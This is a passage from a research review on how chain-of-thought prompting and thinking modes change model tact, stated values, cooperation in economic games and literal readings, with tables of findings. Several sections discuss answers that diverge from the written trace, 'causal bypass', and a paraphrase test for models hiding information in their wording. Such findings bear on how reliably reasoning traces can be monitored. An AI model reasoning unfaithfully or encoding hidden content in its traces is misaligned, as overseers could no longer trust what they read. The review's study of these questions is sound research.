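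That seems to support the register explanation, because a sample answer shows the model what kind of exchange it is in. But it also shows the model exactly what to do, which is a stronger hint than a change of tone. Tsvilodub and colleagues also always listed the most useful option first to help the models, so a model that had merely learned to name the first item would have appeared to understand the customer.

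In the first experiment, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt made no qualitative difference to the results. When the example contained only an explanation, the phrase led to some replies that spelled out the same reasoning but never answered the customer.

Newer evidence suggests that reasoning can make a model withhold information. In a game described in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), a model can tell another player what it knows or pass. Without thinking, models tended to tell by default, even when the other player was an opponent, or a teammate who already believed the truth. Models did better with thinking, and in some traces they worked out that passing was the better move. Reasoning seems to add or remove information depending on whether the task gives the model a reason to withhold it.

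### Replies to awkward messages

*SI-Bench* tests tact more directly. It has 2,221 real conversations from a Chinese social networking app, each ending with a message that is hard to answer, such as a hint, a sarcastic remark, a rejection or a test of commitment. The model writes the user's next message. For 312 of these conversations, eight models each wrote one reply directly and another after a set analysis. The analysis covered the other person's motive, its cause and their emotional attitude, then what the user should aim for and how to achieve it. Three graduate students with backgrounds in psychology and linguistics scored the replies without knowing which was which, and chose the better one even when the scores were equal.

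The reply written after the analysis won less than half of the comparisons for every model, ranging from 31.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 48.6% for GPT-4o. It still had the higher average score for three of the eight models, including GPT-4o. The rubric had only three grades (0, 5 and 10), so ties were probably common and many of the losses were probably narrow.

Several models scored higher than a human expert on analysing the situation but then wrote a worse reply than the expert did, so misreading the situation wasn't the problem. In one exchange about whether to have a call, a model sensibly recommended in its analysis shifting the topic, but its reply followed this too literally and changed the subject. The judges much preferred the direct reply, which stayed with the conversation but turned it from negotiation into light companionship.

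The human expert also did worse after filling in the analysis. Those replies won 43.4% of comparisons with the expert's direct replies and averaged 6.13 points, against 6.40 for the direct ones. This is weak evidence because there was only one expert, but it suggests that the form itself makes replies worse, for people as well as models. A further test removed one part of the analysis at a time. Without the part on the other person's motive, the score of one of ByteDance's Doubao models rose from 4.32 to 5.91, while that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max fell from 5.23 to 3.41. The findings therefore apply to a particular template, and a freer chain of thought might do less harm. One of the models, Doubao 1.6 Thinking, is built to reason, so its direct replies may have involved reasoning too.

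To earn 10 points, a reply had to take control of the conversation and show some charisma. A warm but passive reply would get 5, so a losing reply wasn't necessarily less kind. *SI-Bench* shows that the set analysis made replies less skilful in this sense, but not whether it made them more or less honest.

### Values and opinions

If reasoning made models more sociable, the values they express might also change. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They asked each question in 625 described situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. They then converted the answers into scores for ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including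 power, achievement, hedonism (pleasure) and benevolence (care for the people around you).

"Let's think step by step" changed the average scores only slightly. Hedonism rose by 0.056, achievement rose by 0.047 and power fell by 0.014. For comparison, a prompt designed to raise one model's power score took it from 0.44 to 0.85. The study concludes that reasoning favours "conservation and self-enhancement", but such small changes are weak support for that, especially since power, which fell, is a self-enhancement value. Reasoning had little effect on the group of values that includes benevolence, the value that a sociable shift would most plausibly raise.

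The study's more telling result is about the situations. To measure how strongly each of the four pressures moved a value, Zhang, Chen and colleagues fitted the size of the movement to

|χ| · p − γ · p²,

where p is the strength of the pressure, χ is how strongly the value responds at first, and γ allows the response to level off. Across all values and pressures, responsiveness fell from 1.58 without reasoning to 1.39 with it. (The study's text calls this an 8% drop, but the figures give 12%.) The response to economic pressure, social norms and hierarchy fell by 10% to 14%, while the response to risk rose by 13%.

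If reasoning had simply made the models more sociable, they should have responded more strongly to social norms and hierarchy. The fall is evidence against that explanation, and it fits better with the finding by Murthy and colleagues that reasoning models gave more weight to information than to a listener's feelings. The rise for risk suggests that reasoning didn't just make the models less responsive to their circumstances. But the survey didn't involve a conversation with someone whose feelings could be hurt, and ignoring a described social norm is different from disappointing the person who asked the question.

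Reasoning also seems to have a modest effect compared with ordinary instructions. In both small models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked on a separate dataset, prompting moved all ten values further than a chain of thought did.

Opinion surveys give more mixed results. In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models about 20 topics, such as free speech, surrogacy and AI regulation. They scored each answer from −1 to 1 according to which side it took, with 0 for a neutral answer or a refusal, and averaged the absolute values of the scores to measure how strongly each model took sides. Telling the models to reason first strengthened the stances of six and weakened those of four.

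The five models with the mildest stances became more opinionated, with GPT-4o going from 0.45 to 0.64. The three with the strongest stances became milder, with Llama 3.3 70B going from 0.79 to 0.69. The gap between models narrowed, but it should have widened if reasoning amplified each model's existing leaning. Nine of the ten models also became slightly less likely to repeat an answer when asked again, whereas the simplest version of the amplification explanation predicts more consistent choices.

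### Giving and cooperating

Games with money let researchers measure generosity without judging tone. In a public goods game, each player can keep some money or put it into a common pot, which grows and is split equally among all players. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used groups of four and doubled the pot. A player who puts in one point gets only half a point back, so each player earns more by keeping it. But if everyone contributes everything, they all double their money.

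GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered in a single step. With five or six written steps, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking the model to reconsider a first decision had a similar effect. Li and Shirado compare this with an experiment in which people were more generous when they decided quickly, though that finding is contested.

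They then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. Contributions fell from 96 in 100 trials with GPT-4o to 20 with o1, from 100 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2 with its thinking version, and from 23 with DeepSeek-V3 to 0 with DeepSeek-R1. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they fell only from 99 to 93 when its thinking feature was on. The Claude comparison is the cleanest because the others involve separately trained models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) raises the same problem with comparing older models to newer reasoning ones, which also differ in training data, scale and safety tuning.

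Strategy can't explain all of these results. In the dictator game, a player splits a sum with someone who has no say, so the player doesn't need to predict a response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away 41% on average without thinking and 32% with it, and the reasoning models in the other three families also gave less.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens per round and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6.

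Within a single reasoning model, however, more reasoning went with larger contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its choices also became more extreme, which the averages don't show. The share of contributions of 15 tokens or more rose from zero at low effort to 66% at high effort, while the share of five or fewer rose from 7% to 30%.

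Later studies suggest the link between reasoning and selfishness is even weaker. Many of them use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its reasoning ability did. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%, a negligible difference compared with the gap between developers.

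*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) varied how similar the two players were and ran Gemini models at four levels of reasoning effort, the lowest with no chain of thought. The overall pattern of cooperation stayed much the same, but the switch from one choice to the other was gradual with little reasoning and very sharp with a lot. The amplification explanation predicts this, since a more consistent player switches abruptly once the other option becomes preferable.

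The content of the reasoning may matter more than the amount. In Li and Shirado's main experiment, GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps before working through them, and one list ended with a step to "ensure self-interest", which the rules of the game don't require. Such a step adds a goal to the method, and the drop in generosity may be due more to the goal.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this in games of up to 500 rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation broke down as the models saw more of the past, and removing the written reasoning often made the breakdown less severe. But when the researchers trained Mistral 7B on traces that looked ahead to future rounds, its cooperation at the longest memory setting rose by 15 to 79 points, depending on the game. They chose the traces for their style of reasoning, not the final decision, but 98% ended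 in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. Still, training on one game also helped in three others, which is hard to explain by memorised moves.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports similar results for dilemmas about protection. Models sometimes chose to protect a particular subject instead of comparing the consequences of two actions. Inserting reasoning that put protection first made this choice more likely. Raising the thinking effort made it less common in several models, but there was no steady trend across all of them.

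Models that reason can be more responsive to feelings than models that don't. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models play the dictator game with sums of $5 to $15, in a sad or a neutral state. Thinking models gave more when sad, as people tend to, while models without thinking showed weaker and less consistent effects. This contrasts with the reduced response to social pressure in the values survey, although sadness and social hierarchy are very different influences.

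### Directions compared

The table lists the main changes. The sizes use different scales, so they can't be compared directly across rows.

| Task | What differed | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and advice (Liang and colleagues) | Instruction to reason first | More empty rhetoric and paltering, fewer weasel words in most models | +20.9 and +11.5 points in GPT-4o-mini |
| Suggesting an alternative (Tsvilodub and colleagues) | Example with an explanation but no answer | More replies with only the best option, almost as many full lists | 6% to 28%, and 42% to 39% |
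| Awkward messages (*SI-Bench*) | Set analysis before the reply | Judges preferred the direct reply | Analysed reply won 31.2% to 48.6% of comparisons |
| Values survey (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | Step-by-step prompt | Slightly more hedonism and achievement | +0.056 and +0.047 |
| Values survey, described situations (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | Step-by-step prompt | Weaker response to economic pressure, norms and hierarchy, stronger response to risk | −10% to −14%, and +13% |
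| Opinion survey (Kour and colleagues) | Instruction to reason first | Stronger stances in six models, weaker in four | From +0.19 to −0.12 |
| Public goods game, GPT-4o (Li and Shirado) | 15 written steps | Less cooperation | 96% to 33% |
| Public goods game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Li and Shirado) | Thinking on | Slightly less cooperation | 99 to 93 of 100 trials |
| Repeated public goods game, o3-mini (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | High instead of low effort | More giving, with more extreme choices | 9.3 to 12.6 of 20 tokens |
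| Prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Affonso) | Thinking version | Almost no change | 28.5% to 26.5% |

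## The instruction and the written reasoning, tested separately

To find out whether a step-by-step prompt changes an answer directly or through the trace it produces, researchers have either kept models from writing a trace or given them an altered one. Nearly all of these experiments count correct answers and few look at tone, so they are better evidence about arithmetic than about the cake example.

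### Requested and forced answers

Testing the instruction alone requires an answer with no written reasoning before it, and asking for one often fails. Ariel and colleagues checked 20 published comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers, and in 16 of them nothing kept the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. They call such an answer a requested answer. To get a forced answer, they wrote the start of the reply themselves, up to the opening of the box for the final result, and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

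One question was what to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. A Qwen model, told to give only the final answer, wrote an 84-token explanation of reciprocals and correctly answered 3/2. When forced to answer without the explanation, it incorrectly put "10 × 3/2" in the box.

Models often disobeyed in this way. Across 29 openly available models, an average of 43% of requested answers on each of two maths tests were longer than 16 tokens, as were 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Even when the prompt said "Do not show any working under any circumstances", a third of the answers were long. Five sample questions with bare answers worked much better than any instruction, cutting the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. A sample answer had much the same effect on GPT-3 in the café experiment.

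Some long answers only restated the question, but as a group they were far more accurate. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 38.0% of the long requested answers were right. On the same questions, the models got 17.7% right when forced and 46.9% with a chain of thought.

The most accurate model in the study, Qwen4-Max, ran with its thinking mode off but still gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. A judge model checked 80 of its long maths answers and found a step of reasoning in every one. Its requested answers already had much of the benefit of written reasoning, so a step-by-step prompt raised their accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 16.0 for its forced answers.

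Ariel and colleagues also tried six wordings of the request for the final answer, from one that didn't mention working to the outright ban. The wording affected how often models reasoned, and requested answers were more accurate under wordings that led to more reasoning. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%. So on maths problems, the wording seems to have mattered because of the text it led models to write, as the reasoning explanation predicts. If some wordings had improved the answer directly, by evoking a more careful manner, forced accuracy should have changed too.

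However, none of the six wordings was a step-by-step prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what "Let's think step by step" does to an answer when the model can't write any steps. It also couldn't have detected a change in tone, because the scored answers were only numbers in a box. A phrase could change how a model breaks bad news to a friend without affecting any of these scores. As Ariel and colleagues point out, starting a reply and cutting it short can itself change how some models answer, so a forced answer may differ from an ordinary one in more than the missing reasoning.

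### Some formats invite more reasoning

Stopping a model from reasoning is harder on some questions than on others. *Thinking Inertia* tested six models on yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended maths problems, with thinking off or at its lowest setting. In one condition, the prompt also told them to answer directly without any reasoning. A judge model checked the text for at least one real inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. In another condition, the researchers began the reply with "The answer is" and an open box, but set no tight limit on what followed.

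| Question format | Answers with visible reasoning, thinking off | The same, when also told not to reason | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, reply begun for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 32.8% |

The accuracy figures cover only the four models whose replies the researchers could begin.

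The open-ended questions were all maths, so the subject matter might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and gave all the versions to Qwen3-32B. The model wrote visible reasoning in 36.9% of replies when the question proposed an answer to confirm or reject, 87.0% when it listed options, and 90.1% when the model had to produce the number. The format clearly matters, although most of the difference is between yes/no questions and the other two formats.

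Starting the reply for the model didn't reliably prevent reasoning either. Some models filled in the box and then kept reasoning, and others reasoned inside the box, which is a good reason for the 16-token limit.

That limit is awkward for social questions. A model can pick one of a few phrases about the cake in 16 tokens, but a message to the friend who baked it may need several sentences. The reasoning is also harder to separate from the answer. "The middle sank, so maybe give it ten more minutes" contains an inference, but it would also be a good thing to say to the friend.

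### Thinking without writing it down

Another way to isolate the instruction is to tell a model to reason but not to write down the results. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tried this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored zero on most shift levels when it had to give the decoded word immediately. It averaged 32% accuracy when it worked through the word one letter at a time.

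Prabhakar and colleagues then kept the format but told GPT-4 to write an asterisk wherever it would have written a decoded letter. In a second version, they asked it to think of the correct letter without writing it down, and showed it an example with the letters visible followed by the same example with asterisks. With either version, GPT-4 did about as badly as when it was asked for the word immediately.

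The prompt still described a step-by-step method, and the reply still had the layout of one. Only the decoded letters were missing, and without them the instruction and format gave almost no benefit on this task. The result may not apply to choosing "not amazing" over "terrible", because that choice may not require the model to keep any intermediate results, while decoding a seven-letter word requires seven. GPT-4 is also an old model, with no training in a built-in thinking mode.

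### Commands, descriptions and authority

Evidence from outside arithmetic suggests that the social framing of an instruction affects what models do. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) tested 400 opening phrases on 50 pairs of directives to see whether they changed which directive a model prioritized. They did in all five openly available models, by more than the length or position of the added text could explain. The most effective kinds of framing were similar across models.

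Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, makes the stronger claim that models treat instructions as social acts. A command such as "NEVER do X" exercises authority, and languages differ in how forceful a command sounds. "X: disabled" states a fact, so translation should change its effect less. Mason had a model translate the system prompt (the standing instructions) of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and measured how well four models followed individual instructions.

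Mason took an instruction that restricted which tools a model could use while committing code changes and rewrote it as a list of what was disabled and what was required. The variance in compliance across the four languages fell by 81%, from 0.157 to 0.029. Most of the drop came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from never following the instruction in Mandarin to always following it. Gemini Flash 2.0 failed in every language with both wordings.

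The statistical evidence for this result is weak. None of the 21 instructions that Mason left alone showed as large a change, which gives p = 0.045 (1 in 22), the lowest value this test could have produced.

It's also unclear whether authority was the cause. The rewrite replaced a description of a workflow with a flat list, which may be easier to follow. Mason's survey of 22 instructions in the prompt also suggests this explanation. The group that varied less across languages, which Mason labels declarative, included plain commands of the form "Do X" and "Don't do X". Instructions of the form "When X, do Y not Z" varied 2.9 times as much. If the force of a command caused the variation, "Don't do X" instructions should have varied widely too.

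A further experiment fits the social reading better. In Spanish, removing instructions from the prompt slightly improved Haiku's overall compliance, as if the instructions were interfering with each other. After Mason rewrote three commands as descriptions, removing instructions made compliance worse, as it did in English. Some instructions that Mason hadn't changed also started to help. Clearer wording in the three rewritten instructions wouldn't obviously make the others more effective, though a less cluttered prompt might.

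Wording can therefore change which instructions a model follows, so an instruction signal is plausible. But neither study tested chain of thought or measured whether replies became kinder or longer.

### The same steps in different words

If the tone of the trace is the signal, rewriting the trace in another tone should change the answer, even when every step stays the same. Wang and Reid came close to this test in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026), although they were interested in length. In one of their problems, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The concise trace is three lines of equations, while the wordy one goes through the same operations in the same order in full sentences, starting with "Starting from the initial count, we have six toys". They masked the numbers so that a model couldn't copy the result, then asked it to complete "The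 answer is".

Across eight tests and four models, the wordy trace usually did better, typically by 1 to 4 points, though many of the differences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some differences were much larger. On puzzles about flipping coins, wordy traces lowered one Qwen model's score by 20.6 points and raised another's by 16.4.

Equations and prose belong to different registers, so this result is some evidence that register has little effect on arithmetic. It isn't evidence about tact, because the prose traces were stiff and formal, nobody wrote a friendly version, and the experimenters scored only the final answer.

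Another problem with rewritten traces is that a model wouldn't have written them. In a pilot, Wang and Reid checked 335 wordy rewrites, and the model would have started every one with a different token. So they also compared traces that models had written naturally. They sampled many attempts at each question from 25 models and paired short traces with ones that followed the same plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, accuracy on MATH-500 was on average 0.5 points lower with the longer traces. For a family of smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, it was 1.9 points higher.

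Models tend to write more when they are struggling, so long traces look harmful unless the plans are matched. Wang and Reid also had a judge model label the function of the additional text, without showing it which answers were right. Restating and elaborating made no difference, but the longer traces that did help tended to contain checks of the result.

### Filler, errors and paraphrase

In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid turned correct solutions to GSM8K problems into traces of different lengths. A trace with 19 words of correct reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over a direct answer, depending on the model. Padding this trace to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. A trace with about 139 words of real reasoning beat the padded one in all six models, by 2 to 25 points. Length alone seems unlikely to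 explain these results.

Replacing one correct step with a wrong one lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points. The effect was worse on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions depend on unstated facts. There, models given a corrupted trace scored 9 to 34 points lower than when they answered directly, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

StrategyQA is closer to everyday conversation than GSM8K is, and models can often answer its questions without a written trace. But a bad trace could still cause models to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Even with correct traces, two of the four models tested scored about 4 points lower on StrategyQA when the trace was wordy than when it was concise.

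*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested phrasing directly in an earlier experiment. One model reworded the beginning of a reasoning trace without seeing the question. The model being tested, a 175-billion-parameter assistant, then continued from the reworded text and answered the question. Its accuracy was about the same as with the original wording on almost all of the eight multiple-choice tests.

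Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test works well for its intended purpose, checking whether models hide useful information in their choice of words. It is a weaker test of register. In their published example, a textbook-like comparison of light and sound is reworded into another textbook-like comparison. The register stays the same, so the register explanation doesn't predict any change.

They did consider something close to the register explanation in a footnote, which suggested that the style of a trace might improve answers by prompting the model to imitate a more cautious or thoughtful person. They cited Wei and colleagues' evidence against this and didn't investigate it further. Their idea also concerns better answers, whereas a shift to a more sociable register could leave accuracy unchanged.

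### Giving one model another model's trace

A trace transplant tests whether an effect transfers along with the written reasoning. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used one on questions that divide people. Most of the questions present two statements and ask whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. For instance, some people might accept that a man holding a guitar is a musician, and others might not. The rest ask which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. Each question came with the judgements of 100 people, so Chen and colleagues could compare a model's probabilities for the options with how those people split.

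Seven openly available reasoning models wrote traces, and every model then answered after reading traces by each of the others. For each measure, Chen and colleagues fitted a simple sum to the resulting grid of scores:

score = overall average + effect of the answering model + effect of the trace's author + remainder.

They then worked out how much of the variation in the grid each part accounted for. An answer counted as accurate if the model's top choice matched the most common human judgement. On the three sets of questions, the trace's author accounted for 98.6% to 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, and the answering model for at most 0.2%.

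By contrast, the rest of the distribution depended mostly on the answering model, which accounted for 68% to 83% of the variation in how far its probabilities were from the human split. The trace's author accounted for 9% to 22%. On the two sets with three options, the answering model also accounted for most of the variation in how well its ranking of the options matched the human ranking. So two models that read the same trace might both choose "neither", but one might give it a probability of 95% and the other 60%, depending on their prior leanings.

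The 99% figure is a share of the differences between scores, and those differences can be small. On one of the sets, the seven models' accuracies after reading their own traces ranged only from 61% to 69%. The figure also doesn't mean that the traces improved the answers. On that set, five of the seven models became less accurate after reasoning, although their probabilities mostly moved closer to the human split.

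Traces usually end by stating a conclusion. The trace's influence on the model's top choice jumped when the model received the last part of the text, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of an explicit verdict from the effect of everything before it. A model that reads "so the answer is neither" may choose "neither" without using the argument.

The same problem would arise with the cake. If a trace ends "so I'll tell her it was not amazing", most models would probably tell her that, whoever wrote the trace. This would show that the verdict depends on the text, but not whether the writer's arguments, tone or bare conclusion was responsible. Chen and colleagues' traces also all came from reasoning models working normally. Separating the trace from the instruction would require putting a trace written under a step-by-step prompt into an ordinary chat, which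 nobody did.

### Answers that depart from the trace

Models don't always follow what they have written. In the cipher experiment, Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters GPT-4 decoded with its final answer. They describe how a model that has decoded S, T, A and Z might answer STAY because it is a likelier word. This can correct a decoding mistake or make the answer wrong when the letters were right. With a shift of four and ordinary words, GPT-4 decoded at least one letter wrongly in 74 of 100 words but still got 34 of those words right. When the correct answer was a nonsense string such as "xcbrouw", it decoded every letter correctly 21 times but gave a different final answer in 14 of those cases.

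Something similar could happen with tact. A trace might end with the conclusion that the friend needs to hear the truth, and the model might still reply "It was lovely!" because people often say that about cakes. Even if the trace looked sensible, it would be a poor guide to the answer.

How much a model relies on its trace also varies by task. Lanham and colleagues compared answers given with and without the trace. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.

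The size of the accuracy gain was a poor guide to how much the answers depended on the trace. On LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning, writing a trace improved accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other test except AQuA. Reasoning changed many answers there, which accuracy alone would not have shown. A change in tone could also change many answers with little effect on accuracy.

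Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, looked for this independence inside a model. They ran the same question with and without a trace. In the run with the trace, they replaced the model's internal activity at the trace's positions with activity from the other run, and measured how much less likely the answer became. As a control, they did the same at random positions outside the trace. If D is the drop for the trace and C the drop for the control, their score is

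(D − C) / (D + C),

with negative values set to zero. A score of zero means that disrupting the trace did no more damage than disrupting anything else.

Both of their factual questions scored zero. Two of the three logic problems scored 0.37 and 0.56, and the three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.13. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call the low scores causal bypass, meaning that the model reaches its answer without going through the trace. The idea is useful, but this evidence for it is very weak, because the main test had only those eight questions and the model had only half a billion parameters, far below the size at which Wei and colleagues found any benefit from chain of thought.

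### Harder questions, heavier reliance

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, propose that reliance varies so much because models rely on the trace when a question is hard for them. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer. MMLU is the multiple-choice test that mostly measures knowledge.

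| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma had originally answered 86.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly, 74.8% of MMLU and 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard, so the errors carried through more often on the tests where its original accuracy was lower.

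However, Jia and Mu had changed numbers and operations on GSM8K, while on the other two tests they had inserted misleading claims, such as a confident assertion that a wrong option was right. They therefore tried both kinds of error on easy and hard arithmetic, and both misled Gemma more often on the hard problems. Changed numbers led it to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on a harder set of calculations. Misleading claims did so 6.5% and 18.6% of the time.

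Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. That seems to understate the effect of the kind of error, given the gap between 64.5% and 18.6% on the same calculations. A trace may matter most when it contains something the model needs for the task, such as a running total.

Within MMLU, where every question has four options, the figure ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a category called global facts. Jia and Mu regard this as their cleanest evidence. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. Two people who read a random sample of those continuations attributed 24% to the planted error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. That was still more than on MMLU (15%) or GSM8K (0%).

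The DeepSeek model showed the same pattern in a weaker form. It had originally answered 52.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, 38.5% of GSM8K and 20.2% of BIG-Bench Hard, and planted errors carried through to its answers least often on MMLU and most often on BIG-Bench Hard. On those two benchmarks, errors carried through much less often than they did in the other two models. The DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length, and Jia and Mu suggest that it also learned to check its work. Most current flagship models have some training of this kind, so the results from Gemma and Llama may not apply to them. None of the three models tested had more than 9 billion parameters.

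The low figures for GSM8K probably differ from Wang and Reid's results with corrupted traces because of what happened after the error. Jia and Mu let the model keep writing, so it could redo the sum, while Wang and Reid asked for the answer at once. The low figures therefore don't show that written steps are unimportant for easy sums, since a model can ignore one bad step and still depend on the good ones it writes next.

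### Why arithmetic doesn't settle the cake

Written steps clearly help models with arithmetic, and a bad step can lead them to a wrong answer. But the same model can depend heavily on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for school science. So if a model's verdict on a cake changes after it reasons about how to tell a friend, the written reasoning may not have caused the change.

It is also not safe to assume that the trace has no effect on the answer. Jia and Mu's account suggests that it would have none if the question were easy, but they measured difficulty by how often a model was right, and there is no agreed right answer about what to tell the friend. On the questions that divided Chen and colleagues' human judges, the trace almost completely determined the model's top choice. On StrategyQA, a corrupted trace did more harm than having no trace.

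The trace could also affect one part of the reply and not another. A test that recorded only the verdict would count "It was terrible" and "I'm so sorry, but it was terrible" as the same answer. If the trace added the apology, or the step-by-step prompt removed it, none of the experiments on accuracy would have shown the change.

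## When the answer changes during the reasoning

A step-by-step prompt or a thinking mode could change the answer before the model writes any reasoning, early in the trace, or only near its end. If a signal in the prompt causes the change, it should happen before the first word of reasoning, whereas a calculation should change the answer only after the model has written its result.

We can't tell why an answer changed just from when it changed. A gradual drift in the trace's tone over several paragraphs could change the answer as late as a calculation would. But if the answer changes only after several hundred tokens of thinking, the prompt alone can't be the cause, because it was there from the start.

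### Ways to interrupt a trace

In one method, experimenters stop a model after a set number of thinking tokens and make it answer, then repeat this with other amounts and plot the answers against the number of tokens. Another method cuts a finished trace at successive points and forces an answer at each one. This extends the work of Ariel and colleagues, who forced answers without any trace.

Another method is to cut the trace, let the model continue reasoning from that point many times, and count how often it reaches each answer. This shows which answer the model is likely to reach, whereas forcing an immediate answer shows what the text so far supports. The two results can be very different. A student halfway through a simple sum might fail if made to answer immediately, yet be almost certain to get it right with another minute.

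### More thinking, more literal readings

Kou and colleagues varied the dose and also cut finished traces to study "some" and "or". In one of their questions, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy," and the model has to say whether the speaker believes that not all teenagers do. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" the literal one. They left each model's parameters unchanged, varied how much it thought, and calculated the share of pragmatic readings for model m under condition k:

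R_mk = (1/|I|) · Σ_i r_imk

Here I is the set of questions, and r_imk is the share of the model's answers to question i that use the pragmatic reading, excluding answers that choose neither option. The effect of thinking is R with no limit on thinking length minus R with thinking off.

Reasoning lowered pragmatic readings of "some" by 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 51.3 in the larger Qwen3-32B. In GPT-5, the highest effort setting lowered pragmatic readings by 20.6 points compared with the lowest. Of the 40 open models, 30 became more literal, four became less literal, one became more literal in only one answer format, and five showed no clear change.

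The results for intermediate amounts of thinking show that the effect isn't a steady decline. The table gives the change in Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings, in percentage points, compared with thinking off.

| Thinking allowed | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| No set limit | −28.2 | −36.4 |

The model interpreted "some" much more pragmatically after a little reasoning, but literally after a lot. Two studies of the same model could therefore report opposite effects of reasoning just because one allowed less of it.

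When Kou and colleagues cut the model's own finished traces short, the curve had the same shape but a smaller early rise. Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with an empty trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end. That early rise was 16.2 points, compared with 37.2 in the dose experiment. Part of the gap may come from a sentence about the user's limited time, which closed the thinking in the dose experiment but was left out when finished traces were cut. Results at 1,024 tokens were similar with and without that sentence, but it might have a larger effect when the model has barely started thinking. The two experiments also used different numbers of questions. I would trust the direction of the early rise more than its size.

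The late fall rules out a signal that takes full effect immediately. Switching thinking off in Qwen3 amounts to inserting an empty thinking block, so that prompt is almost identical to the one with an empty trace. The similar scores, 38.8% with thinking off and 35.8% with an empty trace, therefore confirm that the method works but leave open whether thinking mode itself carries a signal.

Simple amplification doesn't fit well either, since it should have strengthened Qwen3-32B's existing preference. In one set of runs, the model read "some" pragmatically 65.4% of the time without thinking and 15.4% with it.

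The early rise is also far from universal. Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-reasoning only became more literal as the trace went on. In Skywork-OR1, the pragmatic reading of "or" fell from 75.8% to 45.5% within 32 tokens and then stayed level. This looks more like a response to the opening of the trace than the result of a long check.

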